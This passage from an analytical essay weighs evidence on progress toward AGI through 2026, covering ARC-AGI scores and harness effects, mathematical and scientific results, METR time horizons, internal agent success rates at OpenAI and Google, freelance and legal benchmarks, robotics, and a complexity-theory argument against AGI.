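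Chollet proposed measuring a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills. This measure takes into account the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has already encountered, how much it knows at the start, and how much experience it needs. If two people begin with the same knowledge and become equally skilled at Go, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

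AI systems have often done terribly by this measure. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. An essay from November 2025 estimated that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster, even on the very generous assumption that a human professional needs 23 years of practice. AlphaStar also stopped learning once its training ended, and the essay described such systems as having "frozen skills". Some leading players suspected that its win rate levelled off because the same few opponents kept playing it and learned how to beat it.

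The essay put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. It argued that more training could not make up for slow learning, because the data for many kinds of work don't exist. There are hardly any transcripts of psychotherapy sessions, for example. The world also keeps changing, so a system that needs thousands of times more experience than a person will always be out of date. The essay also questioned whether language models could really think, on the grounds that none had produced a single correct new idea in any academic field.

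Joscha Bach made a closely related complaint to Musser, that today's models must consume the whole internet. But efficiency can mean either how little data a model needs in its original training or how little experience it needs afterwards to learn something new. People come to StarCraft with years of experience of objects, maps and opponents, whereas AlphaStar started with almost none. A language model that needed the whole internet for its training might still learn its next task quickly. Chollet's own tests are the best evidence on whether it does.

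### From coloured grids to games without rules

Chollet released the first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape, or to extend every line until it hits a wall. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language and no knowledge beyond basics such as shapes and symmetry. Every rule is different, so memorizing answers does not help.

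People spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version, reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next four years and still did badly, which was good evidence for Chollet's view that scaling added skills without adding much ability to learn. Then developers trained models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75% in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

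ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in that year's competition, which limits entrants' computing power, scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 70%, according to IntuitionLabs. The foundation announced the latest competition results on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% and the winner scored 91.25%.

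Some of this progress was the kind Chollet had warned about. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the correct colours, although nobody had told it which colour each number stood for.

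ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. The designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so practising on the public set is of limited use.

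The scoring follows Chollet's definition closely. If a typical successful human tester finished a level in *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would therefore score 6.7%. At launch, the best model scored 0.5%.

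The foundation usually summarizes its results as "Humans can solve 100%". This is true of people as a group, but a typical person would not solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test if at least two of them finished it. The typical person in the scoring formula represents only those who completed the level, so the standard is somewhat demanding.

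### Astra's two scores

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The low score puzzled the company because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions.

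The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had a record of its moves, but only some short notes on the reasoning behind them. Once the record grew long enough, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), Sol scored 13.3% in OpenAI's own runs with this harness. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old history instead of deleting it, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text.

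The foundation therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in September both with its standard harness and with an adapter that switches on the developer's own memory features. Scores since the launch of ARC-AGI-3 show how fast things moved, and how much memory matters:

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not given |
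| Claude Opus 5 | by September 2026 | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |

Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did so too, and notes that Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%. The lower score is the right one for comparing the two models, but the higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice. OpenAI's memory features contain no information about the games, developers can switch them on for any long task, and human players also remember why they made their last move.

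A harness that people at Duke University built for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The 97.1% score reflected the designers' intelligence more than the model's.

ARC Prize found that, with the memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra wrote itself compact, almost algebraic notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it publicly acknowledged that it had been wrong. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet brought his forecast of AGI forward because progress had been twice as fast as he expected.

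Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

This skill, too, may come from targeted training. By July, OpenAI had studied the benchmark closely enough to publish advice on it, and it could have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. The foundation's safeguards make such training less useful than it was for the grid puzzles, but they can't rule it out. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance. He was delighted that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had spent nearly a decade urging AI researchers to pursue. He wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended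 real-world tasks.

### Did the foundation move the goalposts?

Astra's score was nearly perfect, but the foundation declined to call it AGI. The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". People have complained for decades that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, experts decide the test measured something else.

The complaint is mostly unfair here. The foundation's April 2026 paper already included its definition of AGI, which covers every skill a person can learn, and called the gap between AI and people a "moving target" that would need new tests as AI improved. The paper was in print when the best models still scored below 1%. The games also cover only a small part of the definition, since they involve no language or other people. Toby Walsh told Information Age that they measure "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which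 is one part of human intelligence.

The foundation did change one rule, which helped the AI companies. In April it had ruled out harnesses for its official scores, but since September it has published results with developers' memory features alongside the standard ones.

The next test, ARC-AGI-4, may be harder to defend. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch it in early 2027 and aims it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. The earlier versions contained only tasks that ordinary people could do without training, so failing them was good evidence that a model lacked something. Most people never invent anything important. If ARC-AGI-4 demands more than the public can manage, a model could fail it and still learn any ordinary skill as well as a person does. The foundation can avoid this by testing the new tasks on members of the public, as it has before.

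ARC-AGI-3 was the critics' best experiment, and its result went against them. At least in its 55 small games, a general-purpose model learned new skills with less experience than people needed. It was still right not to declare AGI based on those games alone.

### One kind of model, many subjects

The November 2025 essay's question about new ideas was also answered within about a year. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI produced a proof concerning the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

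*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), a more systematic test in physics, gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

In cryptography, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worked with one researcher to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) reports that an engineer using Astra took six hours to read an enciphered 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals,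 and that people had used AI to solve dozens of other historical ciphers that autumn. In software, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he supervised Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

Not all of these models are publicly available. Anyone can pay to use Astra, which did the physics and deciphered the letter. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved the cycle double cover conjecture, is also public. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the general public. Faisal credits the Riemann proof to Claude without giving a version, so it may have come from an internal model. Results from internal models are good evidence of AI's progress, but they don't show what the products on sale can do.

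These were all general-purpose models, which is what matters most for the charge of narrowness. AlphaStar could only play StarCraft II, and a chess program can only play chess. Astra played unfamiliar games, did theoretical physics and read Napoleonic ciphers, and OpenAI is unlikely to have paid for much training in reading such ciphers. The claim that AI advances one task at a time, with a separate system for each, is now false. When a single model is useful in many fields, the by-products of pursuing AGI (*S* in the comparison of investments) are also larger than they would be if each field needed its own system.

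Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, was less impressed. He told Musser in September that Astra only did faster what he could have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. That may be a fair description of his own work with it, but it no longer fits AI in general, because AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, which takes creativity.

A better objection is that the successes of 2026 cover a wide range of subjects but a much narrower range of work. People can check a deciphered letter or a translated program, as they can a proof. The foundation's paper argues that reasoning models can automate work when the model knows enough about the subject and something can check its answers exactly, and the 2026 successes fit this description well. People also chose the problems and stated them precisely, which is often a large part of research.

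### Uneven ability

A general model can still be unreliable. In July GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a famous mathematical problem but made little progress in games that many untrained people finish in minutes. Nobody would have predicted this weakness from Sol's mathematical ability, though better memory reduced it.

Progress is uneven as well. Pixel Magazine compares two independent indexes that each combine many tests. Epoch AI's index put Astra clearly ahead of every other model, but Artificial Analysis's gave it 61 points, the same as Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. So Astra raised OpenAI's standard score on ARC-AGI-3 eightfold but brought no overall improvement on the second index.

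The usual word for this is "jagged", but the foundation finds it misleading. It thinks the models still depend on task-specific training, which now covers ways of reasoning as well as facts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this in terms of "knowledge coverage", meaning that a model reasons well about subjects its training covers and badly about others. The foundation exaggerates when it adds that human reasoning has no such limit, since an excellent lawyer may reason very poorly about plumbing. But people can usually tell when they don't know enough and start learning, and a lawyer who spends a year working with a plumber will reason much better about plumbing.

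### Learning on the job

Spending a year with a plumber would not change today's models in the same way, because developers normally fix a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, before they release it. The model can use the information available during a task, but its weights don't change. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and its absence is the strongest remaining part of the "frozen skills" argument. *A Definition of AGI* also gave GPT-5 low scores for long-term memory, which is consistent with this limitation.

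Written records can replace some of it. Astra kept notes in the ARC games, and when the foundation let it run its own code, it wrote a small library of tools for each game. In the maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers in the 2026 competition with a related method. It stores everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code.

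Another method does change the weights. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small model from scratch on the puzzles themselves, including the examples from those it is about to solve. The model trained on a collection of only about a thousand puzzles and scored 44% on the public ones after an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. In December a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. These results suggest Bach is right that learning need not begin with the whole internet. But the small models can only do these puzzles, and nobody has yet shown a system that is as broad as Astra and learns from as little data as a person does.

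For most purposes a company can live with a model that is expensive to train, because it trains the model once and sells it to millions of people. It can also keep up with a changing world, though slowly, by releasing a better version every few months. New versions work less well for knowledge that never reaches the company, such as how one hospital ward runs or what a particular client dislikes. A worker learns such things over months, often without being able to write them down. Notes can record the facts, but perhaps not the worker's judgement.

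ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence on this, because it measures how well a model does the first time it encounters each game. A better test would give a model a hundred related games in a row and measure whether it played the last ones better than the first ones.

The essay's odds of less than one in a thousand still look far too low. Two of its main arguments, that language models produce no new ideas and that they are hopelessly slow to learn unfamiliar tasks, failed within a year. Anyone defending those odds on continual learning alone would have to be almost certain that nobody will solve that problem by 2032 and that notes and frequent retraining will never be good enough.

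## Does AI succeed only in controlled environments?

The proofs, translated programs and deciphered letters of 2026 fit the critics' claim that AI works mainly in controlled environments, with clear goals, fixed rules and results that someone can check. Examples include chess and programming exercises with a set of tests. A hospital ward is not controlled in this way, because nobody can write down everything a good ward manager should achieve, circumstances change daily, and a bad decision may take months to show. If AI can't work outside controlled environments, companies could keep setting records in mathematics without ever producing the extra workforce that the largest investments in AGI depend on.

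### Why training favours tidy tasks

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so it needs a way to score them. Training takes a huge number of attempts, so scoring each one has to be cheap and fast. A computer can run new code against a set of tests in seconds. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where the method is hard to apply because success is too ill-defined or too slow to confirm.

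A little arithmetic shows how much the quality of the scoring matters. Suppose a grader judges attempts correctly with probability *q*. The grader approves a good attempt with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*, so training has only the difference, 2*q* − 1, to learn from. If half the attempts are good, the number of attempts it takes to learn the same amount grows roughly as

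1 / (2*q* − 1)²

Training a model with a grader who is right 95% of the time takes about a quarter more attempts than training with a perfect grader. With a grader who is right 60% of the time, it takes 25 times as many attempts as with a perfect one. Training can still work in that case if the errors are random, but more attempts don't correct a consistent bias. If the grader favors confident prose, for example, more attempts only teach the model to write more confidently.

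Benchmarks favour the same kind of task, since researchers want to score every new model quickly and consistently. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how this happens even when the designers are careful. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, it removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. These changes made the test fairer, but they also removed some of what makes ordinary work hard, such as having to find out what a boss meant by confusing instructions.

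Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress might not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to check.

AI can get things wrong at first even when its work can be checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. This serious mathematical mistake came to light within a day, but it can take years to be sure that a research programme was badly chosen.

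### METR's open-ended tasks

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR also tried to measure work that requires judgement (Kinniment et al., 2026). The models did much worse on these tasks than on tasks with checkable results, where the trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

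One of these tasks was designing new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Designing evaluations is a real part of METR's work, and it is hard to score automatically. A good evaluation has to measure an important ability, resist cheating and produce a result people can interpret, and no program can confirm all of this. METR's experts had to remove or redefine 55 of their tasks, so the standard is high even for people.

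METR's staff did see improvement, however. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with that rating. On either account, after a year of progress the models had still not produced an evaluation that METR wanted to use.

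In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. When experts have to judge every answer, each data point takes hours of their time, and they may disagree. The most detailed evidence about AI therefore tends to come from easy-to-check tasks, which are also the ones it does best.

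METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it. Code can pass every test and still be so messy that no one wants to maintain it. In other fields, METR found exponential trends similar to the one in software, but starting from different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent that can do a week's work in one field may manage only a few minutes' worth in another.

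### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to measure how well agents do the work of the companies' own staff, which nobody has simplified for a test. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system.

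OpenAI gave success rates in a second report on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". The rates count tasks that agents finished without human help, sorted by how long OpenAI estimated a person would take:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents therefore still needed help with, or failed at, more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning. Besides length, the type of task mattered a lot. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Coding is supposed to be AI's strongest area, and engineers can test whether code works. So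 a checkable result helps, but it isn't enough when the task is hard or depends on knowing the company's systems.

The improvement since March may partly reflect better delegation. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed and that researchers may have learned which ones to give to agents. The change in tasks could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, since people tend to try more difficult tasks once an agent has handled the easy ones.

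Researchers at OpenAI use agents heavily despite the failures. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $600,000 over a working year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports use of up to $23,000 a day. When OpenAI asked 101 people about a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

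The same researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. They said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sampled for the report. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These are only a few people's impressions, but they concern the open-ended part of the work, where critics expect AI to fail.

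Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Schoon (2026) reports in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* that some users said Gemini 4 struggled in real-world use despite its impressive benchmark scores, and that Google stood by the model.

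### Twelve minutes or 27 hours?

Naam compared the internal data from both companies with what benchmarks would predict. He converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons like METR's, which gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one in Google's, which puts OpenAI's at 12 minutes and Google's at 9. On staff's real work, agents therefore reached 80% success only on tasks of about ten minutes.

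OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's S-shaped curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness, so two success rates are enough to determine it. If 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours stand for the two bands of task length, the curve gives these horizons:

| Time horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
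| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute estimate is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it is sensitive to small changes in the data because all of the success rates behind it are below 50%. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Still, the estimate would have to be about 100 times too low for the true figure to be 26.7 hours.

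The factor of 133 nevertheless exaggerates the gap, because it compares the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI's staff were using. When Naam compares like with like, the projected horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, so a factor of 33 means a projection of about 6.6 hours.

The two sides also measure time differently. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it estimates at 12 minutes might take METR's contractors an hour, which alone would account for a factor of five.

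A ratio of task times can also overstate the difference in difficulty. If OpenAI's tasks, like those Fithian studied, are about equally hard for AI anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes, an agent that can handle 12-minute tasks can nearly handle 30-minute ones, and the factor of 33 shrinks to about 13. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time barely changed. A factor of 2.3 is far too small to explain the gap by itself.

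Naam lists three objections that critics have raised: Epoch AI's index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some tasks may be impossible. Such a lead could help explain the factor of 133, but not the factor of 33, which comes from comparing the same models. Naam also complains, reasonably, that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's time horizon at work. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a program without giving it access to the right file, or ask for two things that contradict each other. An agent might have a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours on METR's curve. If 15% of the tasks it gets at work are impossible for anyone, it has to complete 94% of the possible ones to complete 80% overall, so its 80% horizon drops to 45 minutes. If 19% are impossible, the horizon drops to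 9 minutes, although the agent is as capable as before.

A good employee would fail at those tasks too, but would notice the missing file and ask for it. Recognizing a badly specified task is part of most jobs, so it would be wrong to exclude all such failures. Still, these failures make an 80% horizon a poor measure of how much an agent can do. The data from OpenAI and Google show that real work is much harder for agents than benchmarks suggest, but the multiple depends so much on the model, how people are timed and the success rate that a figure of 133 means little by itself.

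### Freelance projects and legal work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) offers a more direct test, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The median project had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. People then judge whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's, so the agent can't succeed merely by passing an automated check.

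In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As recently as March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described agents as unable to reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

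AI can now succeed even where a machine cannot check the answer. But freelance projects are more clearly defined than most jobs, because the client has already written the brief and collected the files, and does not change their mind halfway through. An employee designing a building may spend more time finding out what the client wants than drawing the building.

Whether a 41% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can spot the failures. Let *H* be the cost of hiring a person, *c* the cost of running the agent, *k* the cost of checking its work and *p* its chance of success. Trying the agent first, and hiring a person if it fails, costs

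*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*H*

on average. This is cheaper than hiring a person straight away when *p* is larger than (*c* + *k*)/*H*. For a $600 project where the agent costs $20 and checking costs $60, the agent has to succeed 13% of the time. At 2.5%, trying it first would raise the average cost to $665, while at 41.3% it would cut the cost to $432. But if checking takes an expert half as long as doing the work, and costs $300, the agent has to succeed 53% of the time, and even Fable 5.2 isn't worth trying.

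This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers use so many agents even though the agents often fail. A researcher loses little by throwing away a bad experiment or a program that doesn't run, but a subtle mistake in a contract takes much more work to find, and missing it is worse.

Agents have improved quickly at legal work too, but from a lower level. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, built a benchmark of realistic legal tasks for agents. Todd reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The March result appears to come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Todd adds that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. With a success rate of 16%, lawyers are presumably paying mostly for help with parts of their work, not for agents that can handle a whole case.

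### Is messy work catching up?

Todd's estimate that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks fits Naam's figures surprisingly well. Suppose that horizons on messy tasks grow as fast as horizons on tidy ones, but are smaller by a factor *R*. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, messy work lags behind by

*D* × log₂ *R*

months. With a doubling time of four months, Naam's factor of 33 amounts to a lag of 20 months, and even his factor of 133 amounts to only 28. A gap that looks enormous on a chart of today's abilities would close in a little over two years.

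That calculation holds only if AI improves at messy work at the same pace, which Naam denies. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's success rates suggest that both men are partly right. In the rough calculation above, the 50% horizon grew from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes in seven months. It doubled every five months, almost as fast as METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16, a rate that would double it every 19 months.

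To grow 133-fold, a horizon has to double about seven times, which would take three years at the faster pace and eleven at the slower one. Neither figure is a forecast, because there are only four success rates and the mix of tasks changes, but together they show what the disagreement is about. Agents are getting much better at producing something acceptable on a long task, but if OpenAI's data are a guide, they are improving much more slowly at doing so dependably. The first kind of progress helps a researcher who checks everything, but a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs dependability, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each stage of a ten-stage project right 80% of the time gets the whole project right about 11% of the time. At 95% per stage, the figure is 60%.

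Todd's other examples vary in strength. He cites the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who dismissed most AI output as "garbage" in January 2026 but said four months later that agents were doing in hours or days what had taken highly qualified staff weeks or months. This is impressive coming from a former sceptic, though it describes one firm. Todd also reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and that they bring in about 10% of revenue. These sales don't show that the writing is good, and low production costs could explain much of why there are so many such books. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to writing by famous authors more than half the time, but the quiz used short passages and so didn't test whether AI can write a novel that holds together over hundreds of pages.

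Todd gives two reasons to expect the progress to continue. Models carry over some of what they learn on checkable tasks to other work, and tasks differ in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on fuzzy tasks but take longer. Unreliable grading fits his argument if the errors are random, because random errors average out over many grades. Bias is a harder problem. If experts consistently prefer research proposals that sound like past successes, a model trained on their judgements will learn to write such proposals and may never learn to recognize an unusual good idea. Developers can reduce this bias by waiting to see which ideas succeed, but then each round of feedback takes months or years.

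He also suggests that a person or an AI may soon discover much more efficient ways for models to learn, perhaps within a year, because finding such an algorithm is probably a task whose results can be checked. This is plausible where researchers can easily measure the learning, such as whether an algorithm masters a game with less practice. They would still need a good test of judgement to find out whether it acquires better judgement about people or research.

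Todd is right that AI can be worse at messy work and still be improving at it. Scores on nearly every measure of open-ended work have risen within the past year, including METR's ratings of evaluation designs. His estimate of a couple of years is less certain, because no one has a good long-run measure of judgement and the slow growth of dependability is evidence against it.

### Streets and kitchens

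All of this work happens on computers. Physical work is harder to learn by trial and error, because a robot can't practise as quickly as software can and its failures can break things. Developers can train robots in simulation, but a simulation is also a controlled environment.

Driverless cars are the AI systems that have gone furthest outside controlled environments. In February 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel and, by its own calculation, had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. This is a clear success in an uncontrolled environment, because city streets are full of cyclists, roadworks and people who break the rules.

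Waymo does control some of the conditions. It maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, and its staff can advise a car remotely when it requests help. Relying on staff caused problems during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait and added to the traffic jams. Dead traffic lights can confuse human drivers too, but those drivers don't all depend on the same small group of people for advice.

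Household robots were much further behind. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Its robots put dishes in sinks and made beds, after training that included data from about a hundred homes. This was progress beyond the factory, where a robot can repeat the same movement with the same part all day, but the robots still made many mistakes at chores that most adults find easy. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have its staff guide the robot remotely through chores it couldn't yet do.

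## Is AGI beyond present methods, or beyond any method?

Agents' unreliable judgement and household robots' clumsiness may be temporary. Some critics think such failings are permanent, either because no method could produce AGI or because today's methods can't. Showing that no method could work requires something close to a mathematical proof, and six academics published one in 2024.

### The Ingenia Theorem

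The proof appears in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, tries to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can collect error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and the length of the situation strings, *n*, measures how complicated the situations are.

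Ingenia has to find a program of at most *K* bits that chooses human-like behaviour a little more often than chance would. Let *B* be the set of possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the human-like ones in situation *s*. The program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where the margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If one of four possible behaviours is human-like, random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and a program that succeeds 26% of the time could be good enough. Ingenia's method may even fail on most attempts. This problem is AI-by-Learning, and the theorem is that it is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

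The difficulty comes from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example is a string of *n* bits with a one-bit answer. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either a fast program of at most *k* bits gets every answer right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this task is NP-hard, even though the two cases look easy to tell apart. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

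Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could run it many times on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, then test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best. If a perfect short program exists, her method will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance, and if none exists, it can't. Ingenia would therefore have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara's result rules out if NP problems are hard.

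Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call today's systems "decoys". The Dutch magazine Computable reported that van Rooij called AGI with human-level cognition "impossible".

### Human behaviour isn't arbitrary

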